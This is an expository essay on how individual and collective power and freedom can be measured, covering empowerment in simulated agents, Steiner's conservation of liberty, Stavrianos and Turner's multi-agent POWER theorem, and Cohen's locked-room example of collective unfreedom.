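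The second experiment used a simulated flock of 125 agents that move at constant speed and tend to line up with their neighbours. When the agents followed only this tendency, they soon all headed the same way, and their average empowerment fell as each lost control over its own direction. When each agent also steered to maximise its own empowerment, the average stayed much higher, and the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions. In a flock of 100 where everyone else maximised one leader's empowerment, the leader's empowerment rose and it moved against the rest, who lined up with one another and gave up control over their own direction.

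### When there are several equilibria

A game form doesn't include what people want, so we have to assume preferences to find an equilibrium at the doorway. Suppose Ruth and Omar both want to pass, and a collision is as bad for each of them as passing is good. There are three equilibria: Ruth goes and Omar waits, Omar goes and Ruth waits, or each steps forward half the time. If we hold Omar to his part, Ruth has 1 bit of power in the first, 0 in the second and 0.32 in the third. So knowing that they play an equilibrium isn't enough to work out how powerful she is.

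There can be infinitely many equilibria. Leshem and Zehavi (2009), in *Game theory and the frequency selective interference channel*, describe two people who share a radio channel and who each choose how much of the time to transmit at a high rate. If their shares add up to more than 100%, nothing gets through. Every division that adds up to exactly 100% is an equilibrium, including those in which one person has all the time. The combined rate is the same in each, so it does not show how the two people divided the channel.

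People also won't necessarily find an equilibrium by adjusting to one another. If both users in this example adjust at the same time, they alternate forever between both going high, which gets them nothing, and both going low. If they adjust one after the other, they end up at one of the two extremes.

For iterative water-filling, Shah and colleagues rely on conditions from Wang (2025), *Convergence of Iterative Water-Filling in Multi-User Non-Cooperative Power Control*. When interference is weak enough compared with each user's own signal and noise, there is exactly one equilibrium, and the procedure reaches it from any starting point. The procedure may cycle or diverge if interference is strong. Distant members of the flock barely affect one another, so they pose little difficulty. The guarantee is least likely to hold for agents who strongly constrain each other, whose powers are also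 the hardest to add up.

Heitzig and Potham avoid assuming an equilibrium between people partly for this reason. But they found that a single person can produce the same ambiguity. Their example is someone who sometimes makes mistakes and can either keep receiving a benefit or leave it for good. If she expects to choose carelessly later, staying is worth less to her, so she takes less care now. At one particular level of rationality, she could make the right choice about 52%, 59% or 72% of the time, and each rate is consistent with her expecting that rate of herself. This happens only in situations that can repeat, which the 2026 version excludes.

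### Threats that nobody carries out

Predicting what others will do seems more realistic than assuming the best or worst of them, but a prediction can miss a threat that works. Suppose Omar has told Ruth that he will block the door if she ever tries to use it, and she never tries. A record of his behaviour would show him always standing aside. A model based on that record would give Ruth 1 bit of power, when she really has none. The correct calculation depends on what Omar would do if she tried to use the door. Heitzig and Potham's framework can include that response, but somebody has to specify it without having observed it.

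Even with a perfect prediction of what other people will do, these measures can miss some threats. Suppose Omar will let Ruth pass but will scratch her car if she does. Before the threat, she could pass or not pass, and her car would stay intact either way. Now she can either pass and have her car scratched or not pass and keep it intact. She still has two possible outcomes, so her empowerment and her goal-attainment power both remain 1 bit. If we count "car intact" and "car scratched" as separate goals alongside "pass" and "don't pass", the threat raises her goal-attainment power from log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, to 2 bits, because she now decides whether the car gets scratched.

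One could instead measure Omar's influence over Ruth directly. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (2020) uses *transfer empowerment*, the most information that one agent's actions could carry about another agent's later action. This differs from measures of the influence that agents actually exert. If Omar makes the same threat every day and Ruth stays away every day, his actions carry no information about hers, because neither varies. But if he could control whether she stays away by choosing whether to threaten her, his transfer empowerment is 1 bit. It would still be 1 bit if he could threaten her just as effectively but never would.

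## Is the total amount of freedom constant?

In the examples so far, the total could rise or fall. Hillel Steiner, a political philosopher at Manchester, argues that the total amount of freedom is constant. In his view, if Ruth becomes freer, other people become less free by the same amount. If he is right, total freedom is useless for comparing ways of arranging the world, because all of them contain the same amount and differ only in who has it.

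Steiner worked on the idea that the total amount of freedom is constant for two decades, beginning with *Individual Liberty* (1975). He opens *How Free* (1983) with some awkward comparisons, asking whether the average Russian was really less free than an Englishman queuing for unemployment benefit, and whether the citizens of classical Athens were more or less free than people in a modern welfare state. In a footnote he quotes Marx, who wrote in 1842 that the censor exercises freedom of the press every day. The censor has the freedom that the writers have lost. Steiner gives his fullest version of the argument in *An Essay on Rights* (1994).

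### From possession to conservation

Set out as premises, the argument runs like this:

1. Ruth is unfree to do something if, and only if, another person's action makes it impossible for her.
2. Every particular action uses particular things and places at particular times, which are its physical components.
3. So Ruth is free to perform an action if she possesses all its components, and unfree if somebody else possesses any of them.
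4. Two people can't possess the same thing at the same time.
5. If Ruth loses possession of a thing, somebody else gains it.
6. That person gains as much freedom from it as Ruth lost.
7. So freedom can pass from one person to another, but nobody can add to the total or reduce it.

To throw a ball, for instance, Ruth needs her own body, the ball and the air it will fly through. Possession here means physical control, whether or not it is legal, and it includes things she would get hold of if she tried.

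Steiner concludes that there is "no such thing as an absolute loss of (or gain in) individual liberty", which he calls the Law of Conservation of Liberty. The law applies to everyone taken together, so one village can still become freer if another becomes less free. It also covers only what people stop one another from doing. If a storm keeps Ruth from cycling, she is unable to ride but not unfree. Huseynli (2023), in *Bivalent Social Freedom*, defends this use of "unfree", arguing that it matters morally whether workers or a landslide blocked the road, although the driver is stuck either way. The measures of power discussed earlier do not make this distinction, so a landslide lowers Ruth's empowerment as much as a barricade does.

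The law does not specify a unit of freedom. Berblinger (2000), in *Das Recht auf gleiche ursprüngliche Freiheit*, a dissertation on Steiner's theory, notes that Steiner offered no method for calculating how much freedom anyone has and had given up an earlier attempt. This makes it hard to say what stays constant, and the answer depends on how one counts freedom.

### Actions that fit together

Two actions are *compossible* if both can happen. For Steiner, they are incompossible if they need the same thing or place at the same time, or if one depends on a further action that clashes with the other. He cares about this because he wants a set of rights that can never conflict. Suppose a florist has promised both to deliver flowers to a wedding and to return his rented van at once. He can't honour both the customer's right and the van owner's. Rights to particular things at particular times avoid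 this problem, because two people never have a right to the same thing at the same moment.

Ian Carter, who studied with Steiner at Manchester, applied the idea within a single person's life. In *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), he argues that one should count the combinations of actions open to a person as well as the single actions. Berblinger retells his example of Fred and Else, who can each walk down a street, steal a bottle of wine from a shop and then leave the shop alone. Else is a known shoplifter, and a police patrol is following her. She can steal the wine, and she can leave alone if she hasn't stolen anything, but if she steals it the police will arrest her before she can leave. Assuming that neither can steal or leave without first walking there, Fred has four sets of actions available:

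- walk;
- walk and steal;
- walk and leave;
- walk, steal and leave.

Else has only the first three, although she can do every action on the list that Fred can. If each set counts once, she has three-quarters of his freedom. If each set is weighted by the number of actions in it, she has five-eighths.

Carter's approach fixes an awkward feature of Steiner's theory, which is that threats and most laws leave people as free as before. A robber who demands your money or your life might not shoot if you refuse, and a law that only punishes people afterwards doesn't stop them from breaking it. Carter can agree that Else is free to steal and still record that the police take away her chance to steal and then go home.

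Counting sets requires a rule for what counts as one action. In the interview *Grounding Equal Freedom* (Carter and Costella 2021), Carter recalls that this question took him into the philosophy of action. Suppose Ruth flips a switch, turns on a light and sets off an alarm. Donald Davidson thought she had done one thing that fits several descriptions, while Alvin Goldman would have counted several actions. Carter wanted to avoid counting one freedom many times under different names, but still give credit for bigger effects. His solution is to count a consequence separately only if the first action causes it. A driver who signals a turn by stretching out an arm does one thing, while someone who shoots and kills does two, because killing also involves controlling the bullet's path and the victim's body.

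Carter then expresses the result as a fraction. He compares the sets of actions a person can perform with the sets that other people prevent, and weights each set by how likely it is to be available. He calls overall freedom the "expected availability of sets of compossible actions".

### One bicycle and two hours

Suppose Ruth and Omar share a bicycle for two one-hour slots, from ten to eleven and from eleven to twelve. The table gives three totals for each of four arrangements. The first adds up the one-hour rides each person can take. The second adds up the sets of rides each person can take, so someone who has both hours has three sets: the early ride, the late ride, or both. The third counts the schedules each person can choose from, including the one with no rides, and adds the logarithms of those two numbers.

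| Arrangement | Rides | Sets of rides | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth has the bicycle for both hours | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Ruth has the first hour, Omar the second | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| It stands in an open shed and neither would get in the other's way | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| It is padlocked and the key is gone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows show the kind of case Steiner's argument addresses. When Ruth gives up an hour, she loses one ride and Omar gains one, but the total number of sets falls from 3 to 2. Ruth's second hour gave her two extra sets, the late ride on its own and the late ride after the early one. Omar has no other ride to combine it with, so he gains only one set. If freedom depends on combinations, a thing may give more freedom to someone who already has a lot, and premise 6 is false. Taking logarithms makes premise 6 true in this case, for the same reason that powers in separate rooms add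 up. Ruth's four schedules give her 2 bits, and when she and Omar have two schedules each, they have 1 bit each.

The pair's joint power is 3.17 bits if they are willing to lend each other the bicycle. In each hour Ruth rides, Omar rides or nobody does, which makes nine possible mornings. The constant total of 2 bits in the first two rows is too low because it leaves out the lending, and the total for the open shed is too high because it includes mornings on which both ride at once.

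### The seat that nobody takes

Steiner would reject the row for the open shed, because he holds that two people can't both have the same fully specified freedom. He says that Boris Becker and John McEnroe were both free to compete at Wimbledon in 1990, but they can't both have been free to win it, because there is no possible world in which two people try to win it and both succeed.

The philosopher David Schmidtz disagreed in *Comments on Hillel Steiner's Essay on Rights* (1996), a review later reposted on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians. He asks whether both players were free to concede the match. They couldn't both have conceded, but neither did anything to stop the other. Under Steiner's own definition, only another person's action can make someone unfree, so both were free to concede. Similarly, Ruth and Omar can each be free to take the same bus seat because nobody else is going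 to take it. Each has this freedom only as long as the other leaves the seat alone, as in G. A. Cohen's locked room, where any one person can leave if the others stay.

Matthew Kramer, a legal philosopher at Cambridge, takes up the issue in *The Quality of Freedom* (2003), in a section called "Counter-Factuals and Conservation". According to the University of Cambridge, the book aims to show that one can measure each person's overall freedom and each society's aggregate freedom. Kramer starts from two postulates, given in the Times Higher Education review *You have every right to get angry* (2004). The first is that a person is free to do something if and only if she is able to do it. The second is that she is unfree to do it if and only if she would be able to do it but for other people's actions or dispositions to act, which would stop her whether or not she tries.

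On these postulates, Ruth and Omar are both free to take the seat if neither would stop the other. The total is then 2, although only one of them can use that freedom. If Omar would dive for the seat as soon as Ruth moved towards it, she is unfree to take it, even if neither of them ever moves. The total therefore depends on what people would do as well as on who holds what, and it can change even if no object moves.

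Steiner could reply that we should test for freedom by imagining that both people try to take the seat. Schmidtz anticipates this reply and thinks it changes the subject, and Steiner's own definition does seem to support Schmidtz. But the test is useful to Steiner. If he credits each freedom to only one person, people can exercise all the freedoms on his list together, which he needs for rights that never conflict. Kramer's version describes each person's situation more accurately, but anyone who adds up the results will count the seat twice. The same choice came up in the doorway example, where we could measure Ruth's power either while Omar waits or while he steps forward.

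Carter's probabilities give answers in between. Suppose Ruth and Omar share a bicycle, and each can use it whenever the other isn't riding it. If each rides for half the hours in the day, each finds the bicycle free half the time, and the two probabilities sum to 1. If each rides for one hour in ten, they sum to 1.8. The less Ruth and Omar use their freedom to ride, the greater its total, even though there is still only one bicycle.

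Berblinger objects that this confuses what other people can do with what they want to do. Freedom is supposed to cover everything a person might want to do, so he thinks it should also depend on everything others might do to stop her. But this is the same worst-case assumption that made two people who fully controlled a light look powerless.

### Half a bicycle each

Suppose Ruth grabs the handlebars, Omar grabs the back wheel, and neither will let go. Together they control every part of the bicycle, but nobody can ride it. Either of them could have ridden it if they had controlled the whole bicycle alone.

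Steiner could reply that freedom has only changed its form, since holding the handlebars and stopping Omar from riding are also actions Ruth is free to perform. But the premises don't guarantee that these actions amount to as much freedom as riding. Steiner would have to show that two people who each control half a bicycle always have as much freedom between them as one person who controls all of it. If freedom depends on what a person can do with several things together, they usually don't.

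A padlocked bicycle seems to be a counterexample to premise 5. If Omar locks up the bicycle and drops the only key into the sea, he loses possession of it and nobody else gains it. Steiner has a fairly good answer, because possession includes what people would get hold of if they tried, and somebody could probably cut the lock. The answer doesn't work if Omar melts the bicycle down, because somebody can still possess all the metal but nobody can ride it. Berblinger gives the larger example of a war of annihilation, in which both sides destroy goods on a huge scale and neither gains the freedom that the other loses.

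### Refrigerators in Athens

Steiner denies that making things adds to the total amount of freedom, though it would seem to if destroying things reduces it. Nobody in classical Athens could fetch a can of beer from a refrigerator. Ruth can, but the owners of many other refrigerators won't let her take a beer from theirs, and no Athenian was unfree in that way. A new invention therefore brings both new freedoms and new unfreedoms. Schmidtz reports that when he asked Steiner whether the number of options can grow overall, Steiner answered that "unoptions" grow with it, so the net change is always zero.

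The total amount of freedom isn't constant if it is counted as freedoms minus unfreedoms. Suppose ten people each get a refrigerator and let nobody else use it. That creates 10 freedoms, one for each owner, and 90 unfreedoms, because nine people are shut out of each refrigerator. The total therefore falls by 80. It would stay the same only if there were two people, because each refrigerator would then create one freedom and one unfreedom.

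The sum of people's shares does stay constant. Each of the ten people controls one refrigerator in ten, so their shares sum to 1, as they would if everyone had two refrigerators or one person had them all. Berblinger reads Steiner this way, with a total fixed at 1 and an equal share of 1/n for each of n people. But shares of anything sum to 1, even if the thing is growing. On this reading, the law is true by arithmetic and can't show that invention leaves people no freer. Cote (2021) remarks in *Measuring Freedom, and its Value* that disagreements about how to measure freedom are really disagreements about what freedom is, and this looks like one of them.

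Carter also uses a fraction, but for a different reason. He thinks of freedom as a relation between people, not a matter of technology. Once a means of overcoming some obstacle exists, he wants to know whether some people keep it from others. Berblinger accepts that this is useful to know but would report the number of actions as well as the fraction. If Ruth can perform 5 of the 10 actions possible in her society, and her granddaughter can perform 50 of 100, both score 0.5. Reporting both figures seems right for anyone who wants to compare two periods or two countries.

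He also warns that not every invention adds freedom. In his version of Hansel and Gretel, the witch has Hansel in a cage when he gets hold of the newly invented iron file. He gains the freedom to leave, and the witch loses the freedom to keep him and fatten him up. As far as one can tell from the story, the total hasn't changed.

Berblinger's main counterexample is about pearl divers who can't reach the richest oyster bed in their islands because a farmer breeds crocodiles there. They could pay him to hold the animals back, but he charges so much that they do better at the poorer cliffs. After somebody invents the diving cage, the divers can work among the crocodiles, the farm carries on as before, and the islanders end up with more goods. The farmer has lost only the ability to keep the divers out. Berblinger concludes that the total amount of freedom has risen, since the newly possible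 actions are much more extensive than the one that was lost. That sounds plausible, but it requires a way of weighing dives against exclusions, which he doesn't supply. Part of his case is that the pearls fetch a high price, but a high price by itself only moves existing goods from the buyers to the divers.

### Matter, freedom and losers

Steiner's argument runs together three claims:

- the total control of matter is fixed;
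- the total amount of freedom is fixed;
- every gain in freedom has a loser.

Under Premise 4, each thing has at most one controller at a time. The total control of matter is fixed only if each thing also has at least one, and the key at the bottom of the sea may have none. Even if everything has a controller, the total amount of freedom can change. It changed when Ruth and Omar each held half a bicycle and, if one counts sets of rides, when they divided the morning between them.

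If the total amount of freedom were fixed, every gain would come at least partly from somebody's loss, but people can also lose freedom when the total rises. The crocodile farmer lost something when the divers got their cages, and slaveholders lost the freedom to command when slavery ended. In *Liberty and justice*, Bader points out that enforcing property gives owners freedom and takes it from everyone else, who may not use what they own. He still thinks we can sensibly ask which system of property would give people the most freedom, and he treats the question as largely empirical, which would make no sense if the existence of losers meant that the total was fixed.

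One person can gain without anyone else losing. Suppose Omar owns a bicycle but has never learned to ride, and Ruth teaches him. Under Kramer's postulates, he was neither free nor unfree to ride it before, because he wasn't able to and nobody was stopping him. Now he is free to ride it, and nobody has lost a freedom. Steiner could answer that Omar was always free to ride the bicycle because he possessed it, and that he has gained only an ability. That would preserve the law, because the gain would not count as freedom. But measures of power count abilities, so Omar's individual power has risen either way.

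The stronger claim has a political use. Schmidtz points out that if the total amount of freedom can't rise, nobody can defend invading some people's liberty on the ground that it increases the total. Steiner would need an argument against that defense only if the total could rise.

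## Can everyone's power rise at the same time?

If Steiner's conservation law held for power as well as freedom, nobody could become more powerful without somebody else becoming less so. Power is *zero-sum* if one person's gain always means an equal loss for others, and *variable-sum* if people can also gain or lose it together. Many political thinkers have believed that power is zero-sum. *Is Power Zero-Sum or Variable-Sum?* (Read 2012) gives examples from ancient China, old Javanese culture and present-day scholars of international relations.

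### Hobbes and Parsons

Hobbes's earlier definition of power, in *The Elements of Law*, makes power zero-sum because it counts only the excess of one man's power over another's. Suppose Ruth has a strength of 5 and Omar a strength of 3. Her excess is 2 and his is −2. If both double their strength, the figures become 4 and −4, which still add up to zero. Read points out that both could gain under Hobbes's later definition, in *Leviathan*, of power as the means to some future good. Hobbes still expected people without a government to gain power only at one another's expense, because goods are scarce and nobody can rely on trust or law. That reason is weaker where people have laws they can rely on.

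Some modern theorists deliberately adopt the relative view. Robert Gilpin, who studied international relations, accepted that two states can both grow richer but thought that only their relative positions matter in politics. William Riker, a theorist of coalitions, admitted that democratic rivals have common interests but set these aside to study how to win. Read objects that this view takes the rules of the contest for granted. A party that loses an election accepts the result partly because the rules allow it to win the next one, and rivals have to cooperate to maintain such rules. Read counts that cooperation as an exercise of power too.

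The American sociologist Talcott Parsons made the fullest case for the variable-sum view, in essays of 1957 and 1963. He was answering C. Wright Mills, who had argued that a small elite was gathering power in the United States. Parsons compared power to wealth, which a society has to produce before anyone can divide it. Depositors trust a bank with their savings, the bank lends the money to firms, and the economy grows. In the same way, citizens agree to obey a government, which can then pursue goals they share. He gave the New Deal as an example of creating power and McCarthyism, which he compared to a run on a bank, as an example of destroying it. In his theory, zero-sum politics is a special case in which a political system only repeats its routines, so one person's gain is another's loss.

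Read's main complaint is that Parsons describes only the power of the whole system, like an economist who can measure national output but not the income of a typical household. The sociologist Michael Mann applied Parsons's theory to the first states, around 3000 BC. These states created a great deal of new joint power, but Mann suspects that most of their people lost individual power because they could no longer escape. Read doesn't want to call that a positive-sum outcome, but he also refuses to require that everyone gain, since that would rule out any reform that takes something away from the powerful. He leaves open where to draw the line between the two.

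### The best a player could do

A theorem from game theory makes part of this dispute precise. Stavrianos and Turner (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, measure how well each player could do against the strategies that the others are following. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, had already defined POWER for a single agent as the best reward it could get, averaged over the goals it might have. The capitals distinguish it from the everyday word. Jacob Stavrianos, whom Turner was mentoring, worked with him to extend it to a *Bayesian game*, which runs like this:

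1. Chance gives each player i a type, tᵢ, which determines what that player wants. Everyone knows how likely the types are, but players see only their own.
2. The players choose their actions independently. A player's strategy says how likely each action is, given the player's type.
3. Each player gets a reward that depends on their own type and on everybody's actions.

Let fᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ) be the reward that player i can expect from action aᵢ if the others keep to their strategies. Then

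POWERᵢ = average over tᵢ of [maximum over aᵢ of fᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ)]

The player's own strategy doesn't appear in the formula because POWER measures the most the player could get, regardless of how they actually play. If reaching a goal is worth 1 and missing it is worth 0, POWER is the average chance of success for a player who always picks the best action.

Turner first considered assuming that everyone else does their worst, as Miller does for what a person can guarantee alone, but decided that this wasn't quite right. He later warned, in a note on his own site's copy of the post, against treating the reward functions used to train AI systems as those systems' goals. The mathematics doesn't depend on doing so, since the rewards in a game represent what the players want.

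### Total POWER in a contest

A game is *constant-sum* if the players' rewards add up to the same number, c, in every outcome. In such a game, Stavrianos and Turner prove, total POWER is at least c, and it equals c exactly when the players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium. Write Rᵢ for the reward that player i can expect from the strategy they actually follow. The proof has four steps:

1. For each type, the best action pays at least as much as the player's actual mix of actions, because an average can't exceed the largest number in it.
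2. Averaging over types gives POWERᵢ ≥ Rᵢ.
3. Adding up over all the players gives ΣPOWERᵢ ≥ ΣRᵢ.
4. The rewards add up to c in every outcome, so ΣRᵢ = c, and therefore ΣPOWERᵢ ≥ c.

Total POWER equals c only if step 1 is an equality for every player and every type that can occur. Then no player can do better by changing only their own strategy, so the strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

The game of matching pennies illustrates the theorem. Ruth and Omar each put down a coin without seeing the other's. Ruth wins if the coins match, and Omar wins if they don't. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0, so c is 1. Each player has only one goal, so there are no types to average over.

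| Strategies | Ruth's POWER | Omar's POWER | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Ruth chooses at random, Omar always plays heads | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Both always play heads | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If Omar chooses at random, Ruth wins half the time whatever she does. If he always plays heads, she could win every time by playing heads too, so her POWER is 1 even if she keeps choosing at random. If both always play heads, Ruth wins every time, but Omar could win every time by switching to tails, so his POWER is also 1.

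In that last case, Ruth and Omar have only one point to share, but it is counted twice in the total, once in Ruth's POWER because she gets it and once in Omar's because he could have got it. Each calculation holds the other person's strategy fixed, as when Ruth and Omar each had 1 bit of power over the staircase light with the other's switch at rest. In general, total POWER exceeds c by the sum of what the players miss by not choosing their best action. Omar misses a whole point when both play heads. Ruth misses half a point when she chooses at random and Omar always plays heads.

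Stavrianos and Turner find the same pattern in chess between two beginners. Each plays badly enough that the other could win with perfect play, so each has the power to win, even though they can't both win.

They conclude that total POWER tends to fall as players improve, because others can no longer exploit a player who stops making mistakes. That is correct if improving means becoming harder to exploit. Suppose Omar always plays heads and Ruth chooses at random, which gives a total of 1.5. If Omar starts choosing at random too, Ruth can no longer beat him every time, and the total falls to 1. But if Ruth instead notices Omar's habit and always plays heads, she wins every round rather than half of them, and the total rises to 2 because she is now as predictable as he is.

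With two players, each one's POWER equals exactly c minus the payoff that the other's strategy guarantees. Choosing at random guarantees half a point on average, while always playing heads guarantees nothing. Total POWER therefore falls when the players' guarantees rise, though raising a guarantee does not always mean playing better against a particular opponent.

### Is the theorem obvious?

Adam Shimi, commenting on the post, found the theorem underwhelming. He thought it formalized something already clear, that playing better in a zero-sum game leaves the other players less room to get what they want. Turner replied that he had expected total POWER to be constant whatever strategies people followed, and was surprised that it isn't. He also valued a proof that used the same notion of power as his earlier results about single agents. On rereading, Shimi took Turner's original intuition to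 be that power means whether a player will win, whereas POWER is how well a player could do if everyone else's play stayed fixed. He admitted he had missed this at first, and became a little more enthusiastic.

Shimi's first reaction seems fair for play at equilibrium, where the players divide c between them. The result is less obvious away from equilibrium, and another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, pointed out that it raises a problem, because total POWER can be greatest when everybody plays badly. Someone could increase it in matching pennies by persuading both players always to choose heads. Each player's POWER would double from its equilibrium level, although there would still be only one point to win. Everyone's power can therefore rise at once even in a pure contest.

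Kokotajlo suggested measuring "useful power" as each player's share of the total. Turner objected that this would make a changing quantity look constant. Measuring freedom by people's shares of it has the same problem.

### When people want the same thing

Suppose instead that Ruth and Omar want to meet, and each must choose one of two cafés without asking the other. Each gets 1 point if they choose the same café and 0 if they don't. If both choose at random, each has a POWER of 0.5, for a total of 1. If both always go to the first café, each has a POWER of 1, for a total of 2. Matching pennies gave the same totals, so total POWER doesn't show whether both people can get a point, as they can here, or a single point has been counted twice.

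Stavrianos and Turner suspected that when all players have identical rewards, total POWER equals the sum of the most that each could have. The café example shows that this isn't true for every set of strategies, since the total is only 1 if the players choose at random. It can fail even when nobody chooses at random. If meeting at the second café is worth 2 to each of them but both habitually go to the first, each has a POWER of 1, because going to the second café alone gives no reward. Both would have a POWER of 2 if they switched together. Sharing a goal lets everyone's power rise at once, but the players may still need to coordinate.

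Most games lie somewhere between matching pennies and the cafés. Stavrianos and Turner hoped to show that power becomes scarcer as people's goals diverge, and their follow-up, *Game-theoretic Alignment in Terms of Attainable Utility* (2021), proposes a score for how well the players' goals agree:

α = (largest total reward in any one outcome) − (sum of each player's largest reward in any outcome)

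α is 0 if a single outcome is best for everybody, and negative otherwise. In matching pennies with 1 for the winner and −1 for the loser, the players' total reward is always 0 and each player's best reward is 1, so α is 0 − 2 = −2. With 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser, α is 1 − 2 = −1, although the contest is the same. The follow-up doesn't present α as the only correct measure, and it lists α's connection with scarcity of POWER as an open question.

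The definitions provide part of that connection. When each player has one fixed goal, nobody's POWER can exceed their largest possible reward, so total POWER can't exceed the largest total reward by more than the size of α. In matching pennies that limit is 1 + 1 = 2, and total POWER reaches it when both players always play heads. For Ruth and Omar at the equally good cafés, α is 0, so their total POWER can't exceed the reward they could collect together.

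### Mixed interests

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, interests partly agree and partly conflict. Ruth and Omar can each cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect at equilibrium. Each then has a POWER of 1. If both cooperate, each could get 3 by defecting alone, so each has a POWER of 3.

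Everyone's POWER therefore triples when they go from defecting to cooperating, and the total rises from 2 to 6. Half of that increase is real, because their combined rewards rise from 2 to 4. The other half comes from counting the extra point that each could take if the other kept cooperating, even though they can't both take it.

The first three steps of the proof apply to any game, so total POWER at an equilibrium always equals the total reward the players can expect. If the total reward can grow, so can total POWER. The theorem rules this out only by assuming that the total reward is fixed, and Hobbes and Parsons would disagree about that assumption. Stavrianos and Turner propose a broader principle of *power-scarcity*, that one player's gain in POWER tends to come at another's expense. When a reader asked whether this holds in games that aren't constant-sum, Stavrianos said it was still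 a conjecture.

Constant-sum games are also less like ordinary life than they seem. If Ruth's goal could change while Omar's stayed the same, her rewards would change and his wouldn't, so the sum would no longer be c. To keep the sum constant, either each of them must have only one possible goal, or Omar's goals must change to oppose whatever Ruth wants. Most neighbours' and colleagues' goals aren't linked in this way. Heitzig and Potham, for example, treat people's goals as independent.

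Adding up rewards also requires a common scale. If winning at matching pennies matters twice as much to Omar as to Ruth, their rewards add up to 1 when she wins and 2 when he does. The game is then no longer constant-sum, even though the players' moves haven't changed.

The theorem also compares strategies within one game, with a fixed list of actions. A commenter called Pattern contrasted this with real life, where somebody can think of a new option, such as a futures contract. Parsons's examples are closer to real life. A bank or a government programme lets people do things they could not do before, so measuring its effect on their power requires comparing two different games.

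## How should options be counted when not everyone can use them?

Some options are open to each member of a group only as long as no other member uses them. To illustrate this, G. A. Cohen, a Marxist philosopher at Oxford, imagined ten people in a room with one locked door. A key lies on the floor, and anyone can pick it up, open the door and leave. But the jailer has fitted a device that lets only one person through, after which the door shuts and nobody inside can reopen it. In Cohen's story, nobody tries to get the key.

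Cohen thought that each of the ten was free to leave. But each has this freedom only if the other nine don't use theirs, so as a group they are unfree to leave. He called this *collective unfreedom*.

People sometimes defend capitalism by saying that any worker can leave the working class, for instance by starting a small business. Cohen agreed that each worker, taken singly, could leave, because he thought there were more ways out than workers trying to use them. *Are workers forced to sell their labor power?* (Cohen 1985) defends that inference against the philosopher George Brenkert. But there were too few ways out for all the workers, so they were still "an imprisoned class".

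### Ten people and one exit

If we assume that the others stay put, as with the hundred people at a narrow door, each of the ten people can choose to leave or stay. That choice gives each person 1 bit of goal-attainment power, so the sum is 10 bits. Their joint power is only log₂ 11, or about 3.46 bits, because either nobody leaves or one of the ten does, which makes 11 possible outcomes.

Now suppose everyone tries for the door half the time, and one of those who try, chosen at random, gets out. Somebody gets out unless all ten hold back, which happens one time in 1,024. All ten are equally likely to get out, so each has a chance of just under 0.10. A person gets out only when she tries, and she tries half the time, so her chance of success when she tries is twice her overall chance, or about 0.20. Her power is log₂(1 + 0.20²), or about 0.06 bits, and the ten people's powers add up to about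 0.56 bits.

The table repeats the calculation for rooms with more exits, each of which works only once. The last three columns are in bits.

| Exits | Possible outcomes | Sum, others stay | Sum, others try half the time | Joint power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 10 | 0.56 | 3.46 |
| 2 | 56 | 10 | 2.12 | 5.81 |
| 5 | 638 | 10 | 8.23 | 9.32 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The two sums and the joint power are equal when there is an exit for everyone. When there are fewer exits, the sum that assumes the others stay is still 10, so it is the same for an almost sealed room as for an open one. The other sum changes with the number of exits, but it is lower than the joint power because people who go for the door at random get in one another's way, while a group acting together would decide who goes.

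The second sum depends heavily on how often people try to leave. If each person tries the single exit only one time in a hundred, the sum rises from 0.56 to 9.37 bits. The same thing happens with a class of 1,000 workers and 50 openings for small businesses. If hardly anyone else applies, each worker has about 1 bit of power, and the total is about 1,000. If everyone applies and a lottery decides, each has a 5% chance, which is worth 0.0036 bits, and the total is 3.6. Their joint power is about 282 bits in both cases, since together they could choose any set of up to 50 people to leave. Cohen and the defenders of capitalism can both be right about the workers, because they make different assumptions about how many workers try to leave.

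### Is a society's freedom just the aggregate of its members' freedom?

In *Does collective unfreedom matter?*, Schmidt (2020) compares Cohen's prison with one where everybody can leave, one after another. The second prison seems to contain more freedom. Yet if nobody leaves either prison, a standard liberal theory counts every prisoner in both as free to leave.

Schmidt uses *Individualism* for the view that a society's freedom is the aggregate of its members' freedom. The aggregate needn't be a plain sum and could give extra weight to the least free. But if each prisoner is equally free in both prisons, no weighting can distinguish the two, because the ten numbers being aggregated are the same. Heitzig and Potham adopt an axiom of the same name for their AI system, requiring total power to depend only on individual powers.

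So either the total must include something besides individual freedom, or the measure of individual freedom has missed something. Cohen's collective unfreedom suggests the first, and Schmidt argues for the second. He thinks we value freedom mainly because it is good for individuals. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, takes a similar view of *domination*, one person's uncontrolled power to interfere with another. If the domination of a group matters, he assumes this is because of what it does to the group's members. Schmidt also raises what he calls the Selection Problem. Everyone belongs to countless groups, such as everyone with her surname, and anyone who counts collective freedom has to say which groups matter.

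Schmidt thinks the measure of individual freedom leaves out domination. In Cohen's prison, any of the other nine can take away nearly all of a prisoner's freedoms by walking out. She can prevent this only by walking out first and trapping the rest. Schmidt doesn't count that as real control. He compares her to Maria, who can stop Joe from repeatedly humiliating her in public only by shooting him. In the second prison, nobody has this power over anyone else, so each prisoner is freer, and therefore so is the group.

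Matthew Kramer had a liberal answer to the same puzzle. On his measure, some freedoms are worth more than others, and the freedom to leave without trapping anyone is worth more than the freedom to leave by trapping nine people. Schmidt replies with another prison example. You are innocent and the nine others are guilty. Once somebody leaves, any guilty people who remain will serve the sentences they deserve, but if you remain, you will serve life. You can't leave for the first two hours. Your leaving would wrong nobody, so on Kramer's account there is no problem, even though your freedom depends entirely on the nine others during those two hours.

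Schmidt had once sided with Kramer. His doctoral thesis, *Freedom and its Distribution* (2013), attributed any remaining unease about Cohen's prison to a failure of imagination. He reasoned that if nobody else were leaving, he would leave, and the others would reason the same way. This argument has some merit, because each prisoner's power falls from 1 bit to 0.06 once the others start moving, so much of the puzzle comes from the stipulation that nobody moves.

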